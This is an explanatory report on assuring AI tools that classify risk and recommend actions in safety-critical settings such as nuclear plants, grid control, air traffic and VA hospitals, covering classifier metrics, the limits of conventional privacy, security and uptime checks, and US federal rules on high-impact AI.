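# Assurance of AI systems that classify risk and recommend actions in safety-critical operations

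## What these systems do and what assurance has to show

A safety-critical operation is work in which a wrong or late decision can kill or injure people or cause a major accident. Hospitals, power-grid control rooms, emergency dispatch centres and air traffic managers do such work and increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming cases by danger and suggest how staff should respond. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Organisations already review the privacy, security, data accuracy and availability of any data system. A tool can pass all these reviews and still rank a dangerous case as routine, because none of them tests its judgments or what people do with them.

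A hypothetical control room receives ten fault reports an hour. An AI tool reads each report, marks it urgent or routine, places it in the operators' queue and suggests an action. The operators work from the top of the queue down.

### Classifying, routing and recommending

Risk classification assigns a case to a level of danger or urgency, such as marking a report urgent or routine. Routing uses that classification to determine who sees the case, if anyone, and in what order. A recommendation is a proposed action. Each function can fail while the others work. Suppose a report describes an overheating bearing on a cooling pump. The system may mark it routine, which is a classification error. It may mark it urgent but place it behind eight false alarms, so an operator opens it forty minutes late. Or it may classify and route the report well, then recommend switching to a standby pump that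 a maintenance crew has taken apart.

Nuclear power stations in the United States do something similar to the classification step when they screen reports of problems. A typical plant's corrective action program, its system for finding and fixing defects, receives 10,000 or more reports a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023), a page from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association. The reports range from a cracked sidewalk to conditions that might make the plant unsafe to run. A team of senior staff spends many hours a week screening them, and the outcome can vary with the reviewers' experience. The operator Xcel Nuclear therefore built machine-learning models, software that learns patterns from past examples, to help with the screening.

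The police department in Sparks, Nevada, uses an AI assistant to route calls to its non-emergency number. The assistant answers every call, deals with simple questions itself, transfers some callers to other city departments, and sends calls that may involve a threat to life to a 911 dispatcher. The department took 160,000 calls in 2025, 71% of them non-emergencies, and Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* reports that the assistant handled about 1,500 calls in its first two weeks. Someone who calls that number about what turns out to be a stroke depends on the assistant to send them to a dispatcher.

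SMART, a planning tool for air traffic management, is an example of a system that recommends actions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, began using the tool around Washington in September 2026. SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and suggests changes to routes and schedules before congestion builds up. By November the FAA was using it nationwide, according to Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*.

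In practice, a system that classifies reports can end up deciding which ones people read. ScottMadden, a consultancy that sells advice to nuclear operators, argues in *AI in Nuclear Operations* that helping the screening committee work faster is the smaller benefit, and that plants should ask whether every report still needs to reach the committee. Once a plant decides that some don't, a misclassified report can go unread by any person, even though the software hasn't changed.

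### Hazards belong to the operation

Harm is injury, death or damage. A hazard is a state of the whole operation, people included, that can lead to harm. In the control room, one hazard would be a gas leak report lying unread while the operators believe that nothing urgent is waiting. The tool contributes to that state if it marks the leak routine, but its error alone does not create it. At ten reports an hour, a crew has time to read each one as it arrives, and would then find the leak despite the error. The same error leads to the hazard if the crew leaves routine reports for the morning shift.

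Assurance therefore has to cover the whole operation, including the tool. Safety engineers reached this view long before machine learning. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The paper describes drawing the system boundary around the equipment or the algorithm, and leaving out the people and organisation that deliver the service, as a known cause of failure. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that helps residents of a retirement home. It may be physically identical to a robot in a factory, but the two settings have different hazards and need different precautions.

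Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its specification. They trace the accidents instead to safety requirements that did not cover the hazards. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Its requirements had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. This sweeping claim rests on the judgment of two specialists with decades in the field rather than on a tally of accidents. If it is even roughly right, a fault-report tool could meet its specification exactly and still be dangerous, for instance because nobody specified how long an urgent report may wait.

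The aviation record is also less reassuring for systems that use machine learning. Engineers can check conventional flight software because they understand how it works. They mostly lack that understanding of learned models, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the usual substitutes, such as random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, give very low confidence.

In their account, assurance has to show how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that judgment. An aircraft system might have to fail dangerously less than once in a billion hours, and an assessor might be 95% confident that it meets that requirement, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. For the control room, the safety judgment might concern how often an urgent report waits more than fifteen minutes. Confidence in that judgment depends on how much evidence there is and how closely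 the evidence resembles the real work.

### Measuring the classifier

The most familiar evidence is a count of right and wrong classifications. Suppose a tool classifies 10,000 reports, which takes about six weeks at ten an hour around the clock. Of these, 100 are urgent, and the tool flags 90 of them along with 495 that are not urgent.

| | Flagged urgent | Left unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
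| Truly urgent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not urgent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent, here only 90 of 585, or about 15%. (Machine-learning texts, such as *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".) Operators would see about 14 flags a day, of which 12 would be false alarms, and the tool would miss an urgent report roughly every four days.

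The tool classifies 9,495 of 10,000 reports correctly, an overall accuracy of about 95%. A tool that never flagged anything would score 99% by getting all 9,900 non-urgent reports right, but it would miss every urgent one. When urgent reports are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how well a tool classifies non-urgent ones.

The low positive predictive value also comes from the rarity of urgent reports. Five per cent of the 9,900 non-urgent reports is 495 false flags, while there are only 100 urgent reports to find. If a storm pushed the urgent reports up to 1,000 in 10,000, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 900 urgent reports and 450 others, so two flags in three would be genuine. A supplier's figure for positive predictive value is therefore of little use to a control room with a different mix of cases.

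Each flag is usually based on a score. Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues describe *MIRACLE*, a screening tool from Idaho National Laboratory whose model gives a confidence score for whether a nuclear plant's report is a "condition adverse to quality", the industry's term for a defect that the plant must correct. Someone must then pick a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case as urgent. In the invented control room, a higher threshold might catch 70 of the urgent reports with 99 false alarms, about 4 flags a day. A lower threshold on the same model might catch 97 with 1,485 false alarms, about 38 flags a day. The software cannot settle whether to miss 30 urgent reports or send operators to more than a thousand false alarms, because that is a choice about safety and staffing.

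Developers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare models without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-urgent cases flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Joining the three invented thresholds with straight lines gives about 0.97, meaning the urgent report scores higher in roughly 97 of every 100 such pairs. This high figure applies equally to the control room with 4 flags a day and the one with 38. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, but not how many emergencies a particular room will miss.

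All these measures need a reference label, the record of what a case really was. In the invented example the label is given. *Pilot Demonstration of Data Portal for NRC Inspection Preparation* (Strasser, 2024) includes a real table from a trial connected with Xcel's Monticello nuclear plant. Strasser masked most of the digits, but enough remain for a rough calculation. Human screeners had put between 1,200 and 2,300 reports in the "adverse to quality" class, and the machine put between 77% and 91% of those in the same class.

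That range measures how often the tool agreed with the screeners that a condition was adverse, not its sensitivity, because the screeners may have been wrong too. Strasser's table labels their classifications "human prediction". It gives no way to determine which of the 200 to 299 cases that only the screeners classified as adverse were defects the tool missed and which were the result of over-cautious screening. Strasser's slides list validating the results as significant work still to do. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Ahmad Al Rashdan of the MIRACLE team says that the machine outperformed the human in every test. This claim raises the same problem, because testing it requires some record other than those people's own decisions, and the article does not describe one.

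### Advice, action and the person who decides

Some AI systems carry out the actions they choose, while others only recommend actions and leave a person to carry them out. At TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, for example, a tool proposes ways to reconnect substations so that lines do not overload the next day. It narrows a vast number of possibilities to about 20 to 30 plans. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues leave the final choice to the operator, who may know something that the computation did not include. At Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, an AI tool calculates how much balancing power the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them itself. Operators oversee the process and regularly check the results.

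The Swiss tool began as an adviser. Control-room staff hardly used it, partly because it took up too much of their time, and Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, writes that Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use. Between January and May 2025 Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot. Evidence from its time as an adviser could help in judging the quality of its choices, but would help little in judging an arrangement where operators check those choices after the power has been activated. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, also describe an arrangement between these two, in which person and machine each observe, decide and act, and have to keep each other informed. They want GridOptions to prove reliable as an adviser before TenneT tries anything more advanced.

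People who introduce advisory tools commonly argue that advice is safe because a person makes the decision. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy made this argument for SMART: "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America." According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, FAA staff and local facility leaders are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The local leaders can refuse a suggestion, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, and the tool cannot take control of an aircraft. The FAA says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

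Human review offers some protection against bad suggestions from SMART. The tool plans hours or days ahead, which gives reviewers time. Specialists in Washington send each suggestion to a national command centre, which forwards it to the units in charge of the airspace, where local managers decide whether to use it. A bad suggestion would take effect only if all of these people, and then the controllers, failed to stop it. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), Dave Riley, a retired controller, doubts that the tool will fix the staffing shortage but plays down fears of it going rogue, for much the same reason.

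But the argument holds only if the reviewer sees the case, has the time and information to judge it, and is willing to reject advice that looks wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice or miss what it fails to flag despite other available evidence, would weaken the protection. Formal authority to refuse does not show that these conditions are met, and there is little public evidence on whether they are met for SMART. The FAA has reported that the tool helped to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of ten minutes each, but this is evidence about delays, which the tool is meant to reduce. The controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool. In October more than two dozen lawmakers asked how the FAA had tested the tool for safety and trained its staff, and the agency's update of 10 November did not address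 those questions, according to UA.News' *FAA expands SMART AI tool to 22 US air traffic centers* (2026). The FAA may well have good answers that it has not published.

The fault-report tool only recommends what to do about a pump, but it puts the reports in order without asking anyone. An operator can overrule its suggestion on a report that is open on the screen. But the tool left ten urgent reports unflagged among 9,405 routine ones, and operators can't decide what to do about those ten until someone reads them.

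Evidence about such an operation can come from conventional checks of privacy, accuracy and availability, and from inspections of tools already in use. Analysts can search for hazards and model the work queue before the tool handles a live case. Tests on recorded cases measure how well the classifier performs, experiments with operators show how people respond to its output, and trials in live operations test the classifier and operators together. Monitoring detects changes after deployment. An assurance case combines the results into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. Assessors need to know what each kind of evidence can show about the operation and which failures it would miss.

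## Checks for privacy, accuracy and availability

Before the fault-report tool goes live, its owners will put it through the same conventional checks as a payroll system or a parts catalogue. American federal agencies follow detailed public rules on privacy and security, so readers can see exactly what a pass means.

### How each check works

A privacy impact assessment is an analysis of how a system handles information about identifiable people. In the United States, the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003) directs agencies to write down what information they will collect, why, how they will use and secure it, whom they will share it with, and whether people can refuse to give it. The evidence is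 a written account of how the data is handled from collection to destruction. The agency's chief information officer, or another official chosen by the agency head, approves the assessment. The approving official cannot be the person who is buying the system or who did the assessment.

Agencies can skip the assessment if a system holds no identifiable information about the public, and Bolten did not count government staff and contractors as the public. A federal agency with a call assistant like the one in Sparks would need an assessment, because callers give their names and numbers. An agency whose tool reads pump reports probably would not, even if every report named the technician who wrote it.

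A security authorisation is a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to accept the remaining risk. American federal agencies follow a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They first rate the harm that would follow if the system lost any of three properties defined in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that people can access and use it promptly. Agencies rate each property low, moderate or high, where high means that its loss could have a severe or catastrophic effect on operations, assets or people. The highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system. An official who understood the fault-report tool's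 purpose would probably rate it high.

The rating guides the choice of controls, which are safeguards such as access limits, activity logs and backups. Assessors then check whether each control is in place, works as intended and meets the security and privacy requirements. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the system's owner sends the authorising official the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, a dated list of planned repairs and a summary. The official may accept a remaining weakness or demand a repair. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025) applies the framework within the department in seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. It bars authorising officials from owning the systems they authorise.

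In a data-quality review, people compare a sample of stored records with the things they describe and look for missing, outdated, duplicate or wrong entries. For the control room, an engineer might walk round the plant with a list of 200 pumps and valves and check each one against its entry in the equipment register. The manager responsible for the register would usually sign the result.

An uptime target is the share of time that a supplier promises a service will run. It is usually part of the contract with the customer, and the evidence for whether it has been met is a log of outages. A target of 99.9% allows about 8.8 hours of outage a year (0.1% of 8,760 hours). The control room would receive about 88 reports in that time, and roughly one of them would be urgent if the rate were one in a hundred, as in the earlier example.

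An annual availability figure doesn't show when outages happen or how long each one lasts. Fifty-two ten-minute interruptions add up to about as much downtime as one outage lasting a whole night shift, though a crew could cope far more easily with the short ones. An hour of outage during a storm, when many reports arrive, counts the same as an hour on a quiet Sunday. And if the log records only whether the software responds, a tool that instantly marked every report as routine would score 100%.

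### Two meanings of accuracy

Data managers and AI developers use the word "accuracy" for different things. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines accuracy as a legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that personal data is not wrong or misleading about any matter of fact. It defines statistical accuracy as the share of answers that an AI system gets right on correctly labelled test cases.

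The same distinction applies to records about machines. Suppose a report lists a bearing on pump 4 at 95°C at 02:10. The record is accurate if the bearing was at that temperature then. The report's urgency depends on what happens next, since the bearing might seize within the hour or run hot for a month. A reviewer cannot determine urgency by comparing the record with the pump. Someone has to wait, take the pump apart or ask experts, who may disagree.

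Either kind of accuracy can fail without the other. If the technician types 59 instead of 95, the tool may reasonably mark the report routine, and a data-quality review could find the typing error. If the technician types 95 and the tool still marks the report routine, the review will find no error, because the database accurately records both the number typed and that the tool marked the report routine at 02:11.

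The ICO wants organisations to label such outputs as "statistically informed guesses" so that nobody mistakes them for facts. It also warns that when no objective answer is available to test against, a system can look highly accurate while reproducing the average opinion of the people who labelled the data. The Monticello figures had this problem because the only standard was the screeners' own decisions. The guidance has been under review since a new data law took effect in Britain in June 2025, so its wording may change, but the distinction does not depend on British law.

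### A tool that passes every check

Suppose the reviewers of the fault-report tool are competent and careful, and find the following.

| Check | What the reviewers find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy impact assessment | The reports describe equipment and hold no details of the public | No assessment needed |
| Security authorisation | Access limits, logs and backups work; one software update is late | Authorised, with a date for the update |
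| Data-quality review | 198 of 200 sampled entries match the equipment | Passed after two corrections |
| Uptime target of 99.9% | Six hours of outage in a year, or 99.93% uptime | Met |

The room receives about 87,600 reports a year, of which 876 are urgent. With a sensitivity of 90%, the tool fails to flag about 88 of these while working normally. On average, fewer than one urgent report would arrive during the six hours of outage. The uptime target therefore concerns far fewer urgent reports than the tool's classification errors, which nobody has measured.

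The tool's developers trained it on old reports that staff had marked urgent or routine, and nobody has tested whether those labels were right. If night crews used to mark seal leaks routine to avoid calling out an engineer, the tool will have learned to mark them routine too. A data-quality reviewer would pass those labels because they would be stored exactly as the night crews entered them.

No one has had to justify the threshold either. The three settings in the earlier example missed 3, 10 and 30 of every 100 urgent reports. A security assessor might confirm that only two people can change the setting and that the system logs every change, but these controls protect the value those people chose even if it is a bad one.

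The four reviews also do not measure how long unflagged reports stay unopened, which depends on staffing and habit. The reports are available in the security sense, because they are intact in the database and any operator with a password can open them.

The assessors have established who can log in to the tool, but they have not watched anyone use it. Operators receive about 14 flags a day, 12 of them false, and may become slower to respond. They may also accept a suggestion to start a standby pump that is dismantled in the workshop.

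The tool also affects the data that people will later use to judge or retrain it. When it marks a report urgent, an engineer inspects the machine and may record a defect. When it marks a similar report routine, perhaps nobody inspects the machine, and the report closes with no defect recorded. If the developers retrain the tool on these records, the defects it missed will count as evidence that such reports are harmless. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if a prompt repair prevents the breakdown. Checking the entries one by one may not reveal either problem, because each entry can be true.

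### Why passing is not enough

The case against relying on the conventional checks comes down to a short argument.

1. A tool can help to create a hazard by misjudging a report, or by prompting a bad response to it, while every record is correct, secure and available.
2. The conventional checks test how an organisation protects, records and provides information. They do not test judgments about that information or what people do with those judgments.
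3. If a check would give the same result whether or not a failure was present, passing it is no evidence that the failure is absent.
4. So passing the conventional checks cannot show that an operation is safe from such failures.

The overheating bearing shows that such a hazard is possible. The claim about what the checks test needs more support, and one way to examine it is to replace the tool with a version that never flags anything. This version would read the same reports under the same access limits, the equipment register would be unchanged, and the software would run at least as reliably as before. All four results in the table would still hold, although the tool would now miss every urgent report instead of one in ten.

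The point about evidence comes from ordinary reasoning about tests. Nobody can learn a room's temperature from a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees.

The argument gives no reason to think that a tool that passes these checks is dangerous, and the tool may be excellent. The argument also applies only to the checks as organisations usually carry them out, so someone could reply that organisations could do more under the same headings.

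### Stretching the existing checks

That reply is partly persuasive, especially for tools that handle information about people. British and European law requires a data protection impact assessment when using personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, so the law already covers more than who can see a file. According to the National Law Review, the ICO expects an assessment of an AI system to include evidence that the organisation considered "less risky alternatives" and to explain why it rejected them. The ICO also tells organisations to measure false alarms and misses separately, prioritise the more harmful kind of error, and test a supplier's claims before buying. In *Statistical accuracy*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO warns that an accuracy figure is unreliable if the data behind it is wrongly labelled.

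A hospital that followed all these duties for a tool that sorts patients would have to examine the tool's labels and consider its threshold carefully, which would close part of the gap. But the duties apply only to personal data. A report of a gas leak may contain none, and is especially unlikely to contain any about the family living next to the pipe. Even in the hospital, an assessor can write that a nurse will review every case the tool marks routine, and the assessment can be approved without anyone checking whether nurses have the time.

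Under NIST's security definition, a wrong classification is usually not a failure of integrity, because authorised software read an intact report and nobody improperly changed anything. NIST is, however, extending its security controls to AI. Its draft outline for predictive tools (NIST, 2026) includes an example similar to the fault-report tool. In the example, a model analyses sensor data, predicts failures and automates maintenance work orders, and its owners update it based on the maintenance that was actually needed.

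The draft covers much more than passwords. NIST warns that a minor configuration change could make a model's outputs less accurate, and wants organisations to analyse how changes affect the model's behaviour. It does not expect them to deploy a model that falls short of their own quality metrics. It would be sensible for organisations to include sensitivity among those metrics.

But the draft describes the metrics as benchmarks for "resilience against known attack types", and each control that it works through in detail cites a catalogue of attacks, but the case of the tool that learned bad habits from the night crews involves no attacker. The outline also assumes a system of moderate impact. NIST says it will revisit that assumption, and a tool handling gas leaks would probably have a higher impact. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the project's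 web page, describes the work as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence". In October 2026 the page listed no draft later than the January outline.

A more basic difficulty with turning a security assessment into a test of judgment is that assessors need a statement of what the system should do. In NIST's framework, the plans for hardware and software controls typically describe planned inputs, expected behaviour and expected outputs. A developer can write that down for a login screen, but Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the British nuclear regulator, found that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and that their decision-making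 is opaque. Both problems make hazards hard to analyse, and testing can only partly compensate for them.

Adelard recommends considering the whole system before focusing on its AI component, and designing the system so that operators can place appropriate trust in the AI. For a security review, the U.S. Department of Commerce has system owners draw a network diagram showing the boundary of what they want authorised. The review considers operators' access rights and security duties, but the diagram does not show whether an operator is tired or has answered many false alarms.

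In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025), writing as OMB's director, stated that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process from authorising an information system and does not supersede it. Agencies must also meet a set of minimum practices for uses that the policy classes as high-impact. Vought defines the risks from using AI as those that affect decisions and actions, including their safety, and leaves out the privacy and security of the data that goes into a model. The definition covers software that "silently declines to take an action", which fairly describes a tool that fails to flag a gas leak. The policy shows that OMB, the office responsible for the conventional checks in American agencies, does not treat them as covering the judgments of an AI tool. It does not prove that one review could never do both jobs, because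 a government can separate approvals for many reasons.

An organisation could still put everything into one file by adding tests of the classifier, experiments with operators and a measurement of waiting times to the authorisation package. The package would then contain the missing evidence, and its name would hardly matter. This approach has some merit because the authorising official already has the power to stop a launch.

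The drawback is that one person would then have to judge very different kinds of evidence. The U.S. Department of Commerce already advises caution when giving one person both security and privacy roles, because the two fields may need different expertise and their priorities may compete. Adding safety would make both problems worse. A security specialist may want a terminal to lock after five idle minutes, while the operator wants it open when an alarm sounds. An encryption expert may also not know how long the repair of a leaking seal can be delayed.

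### What the checks contribute to safety

The privacy review does little to make a tool that classifies pump reports safer, though it protects patients and callers from other harms. The remaining checks prevent failures that no improvement to the model could fix. For example, the software that passes reports to the tool might cut each one off after 200 characters. If a technician described a noisy valve at length and mentioned the smell of gas in the last sentence, the tool would not receive that sentence and would mark the report routine. A reviewer who compared the tool's input with the original report would find the fault in minutes. Security controls address deliberate interference, such as tampering with the training data or wording a report so that the model misclassifies it.

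Availability matters more once people depend on the tool. Before it was installed, the crew read every report as it came in. After a year of working from the top of a sorted queue, perhaps with one fewer person on the shift, they may struggle with an unsorted list. The 8.8 hours of permitted outage could then be more dangerous than when the tool was new. The controls NIST proposes for its AI guidance include fail-safe procedures, which in the control room would have to cover sorting reports by hand. Managers could test whether the crew can still do this by switching the tool off for an hour on a quiet day, with extra staff present.

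Security controls also protect the value of all the other evidence. Suppose a test in March finds that the tool catches 90% of urgent reports, and in April a contractor raises the threshold without telling anyone. The March result no longer describes the tool in use. Limiting who can change the settings and logging each change lets the control room match a test result to the version its operators are using.

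## Inspections of tools already in use

Organisations often put an AI tool into daily use before anyone outside asks how they tested it. Inspectors, auditors and legislators then reconstruct what the organisation did from documents and interviews, and compare it with what its rules required. For American federal agencies, the main rule is Vought's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Its safeguards are compulsory only for tools that an agency classes as "high-impact".

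### The high-impact rule

Vought defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A tool can meet this definition even when a person oversees the decision. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions in certain areas, including patient diagnosis, medical risk assessment, and the safety-critical functions of emergency services and traffic control systems.

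Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI, or safely stop using it. If a federal agency ran the control room, the practices might look like this.

| Minimum practice | What it could mean for the fault-report tool |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run the tool on past reports and count the urgent ones it misses |
| Impact assessment | Describe the tool's purpose, data and likely effects; have someone outside the development team look for gaps; get a signature from the person who accepts the risk |
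| Ongoing monitoring | Look for worse results after a change in the software, the reports or the way crews work |
| Training | Teach operators what a flag means and when to doubt it |
| Human oversight | Make someone responsible for the unflagged reports, and keep a fail-safe where practicable |
| Remedies and appeals | Let a technician ask a person to look again at a report the tool marked routine |
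| Feedback | Give operators and the public a way to report problems |

These practices cover much of what the conventional checks leave out, but Vought does not set a minimum sensitivity for tools. If testing showed that a tool caught only 60 of 100 urgent reports, the agency itself would have to judge whether it could reduce the risk enough to keep the tool.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after explaining in writing why following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. If an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact, none of the seven practices apply to it. For a tool in a category presumed to be high-impact, an official must put that decision in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Vought does not ask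 for such a notice about other tools.

The decision often depends on the words "a principal basis". Vought accepts that AI can contribute to a decision in a high-impact field without being a principal basis for it. A control-room manager could plausibly argue that the operators' judgment is the real basis for decisions about flagged reports, since they read each one and choose what to do. But when nobody opens an unflagged report, the tool's classification is the only basis for leaving it alone.

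Vought's definition of risk is broader than his definition of high-impact AI. It includes cases where the AI "merely informs" a decision, so a tool can pose a recognised risk without triggering the seven practices. A narrower trigger makes sense because an agency that had to assess every drafting aid in full would have less time for its dangerous tools. But officials classify a tool before it is tested, and one they class as low-impact may never get the tests that would show whether they were right.

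### How agencies met the deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and reported that compliance was uneven. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said it had complied. It filled in nine fields in its public inventory for each of 90 high-impact tools in use, including some that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other tools or returned them to a pre-deployment stage, which suggests that the deadline had some practical effect.

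NASA told reporters that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The Environmental Protection Agency relabeled a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft assistants, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, was among five departments that had posted no update and did not reply.

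The reclassifications may well be correct, since a records system seldom determines whether anyone gets hurt, and laboratory staff may use Copilot mostly for emails. But the inventory doesn't show whether officials changed the label after studying how people used the tool or only to avoid paperwork. The count of 90 completed entries at VA has a similar weakness, because it leaves out any tool that VA should have classed as high-impact but did not.

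### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

VA runs hospitals and clinics for veterans through its Veterans Health Administration. The VA Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog within the department, examined two AI chat tools that clinicians at these facilities were using. Its report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), came out in June, two months after the deadline.

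The inspectors began in October 2025 and finished their analysis in February 2026, pausing for more than three weeks because of a government shutdown. They read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health administration and the technology office. They used professional judgment to decide what mattered. They also used Copilot Chat, one of the two chat tools, to go through transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals. They judged that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions.

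VA had cleared both VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for work with patient information. A clinician enters a prompt (an instruction) and clinical information, such as the transcript of a visit. The tool returns text that the clinician can copy into the patient's record.

VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians did this, so the inspectors looked at an application in which staff shared prompts. They judged 79 of its 135 prompts to be clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. These prompts show that staff had clinical uses in mind, but not how often staff used them or for how many patients.

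VA had not classed either tool as high-impact, so none of the seven practices was required. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors called the comparison flawed. A search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool combines its sources into a new text. A doctor cannot tell what a summary left out without going back to the original notes, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

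The inspectors cited Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical documentation. It found a 1.5% rate of invented content, 44% of which was serious, meaning it might have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. These rates make harm at VA plausible but do not measure it, because they come from a different system with different prompts.

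VA's treatment of a similar tool is harder to reconcile with the search-engine comparison. Ambient AI Scribe, which VA was piloting, listens to a visit and drafts the note for the medical record. VA classed it as high-impact and applied the safeguards, including testing before deployment. The VA Office of Inspector General found that most of the clinical prompts on the sharing site did much the same job. In VA's defence, a scribe is easier to test because it has only one task, while people can use a chat tool for any task they think of. The inspectors proposed refining the prompts and testing them for errors, which would at least cover the common uses.

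None of these tools scores risk or sorts a queue, so the review does not cover sensitivity, thresholds or waiting times. It is still relevant because it shows how tools entered safety-critical work without a safety review. VA judged the chat tools by what they were designed for, and one of its AI leaders pointed out that they were not built as clinical products. Clinicians still used them for clinical work, with training and tip sheets from the department.

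The same thing could easily happen in the control room. Suppose the company gives all staff a chat assistant for emails and minutes. One busy night, an operator pastes in forty fault reports and asks which ones to read first. The answer is useful, and within a month the whole night shift is doing the same. The assistant now classifies risk and routes reports, although the company still describes it as office software in its list of AI tools.

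### How the wrong label can protect itself

A poor classification at VA would matter more because later incidents were unlikely to expose it. The AI teams had not involved the National Center for Patient Safety, which helps to oversee the hospitals' safety programmes, when they introduced the chat tools. The VA Office of Inspector General had already warned in a January 2026 memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the health administration had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools.

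VA hospital staff report errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The VA Office of Inspector General searched it for mentions of AI and found none. The system had no category for AI, although the patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025 and had not received a decision. A safety manager might file a report under what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, and never learn that a chat tool had written the summary the doctor relied on. VA also had no way to identify AI-written records afterwards.

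The search result is therefore compatible with no harm or a good deal of it. The number of reports, 180,000, does not make the result reassuring. The result also does not justify assuming that hundreds of AI errors lie hidden in the system, since the inspectors found none.

An organisation that classes a tool as harmless can get stuck with that classification. It neither tests the tool nor asks staff to report problems with it, so no problems appear in the records, and the clean records seem to confirm the classification. Even an honest review a year later would find no evidence to overturn it.

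VA's leaders put quick access to the tools ahead of safeguards that they considered impractical. One of them said the guidance was to cut unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That is a fair reading of part of M-25-21, in which Vought tells agencies to remove needless requirements and let trained officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. The same memorandum says that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected risk. The inspectors objected that VA had relied on the first part without properly estimating the risk.

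The inspectors recommended that the health administration define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, consider giving the chat tools the same safeguards as the scribe, and add AI risks to its existing safety programmes. The Under Secretary for Health agreed with the second and third recommendations, and "in principle" with the first. The plans include performance assessments before deployment, continued monitoring, and penalties for inappropriate use. All three recommendations have a target date of April 2027. After the January memorandum, VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee, and the centre now plans to add an AI category to the reporting system.

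### SMART's fast expansion

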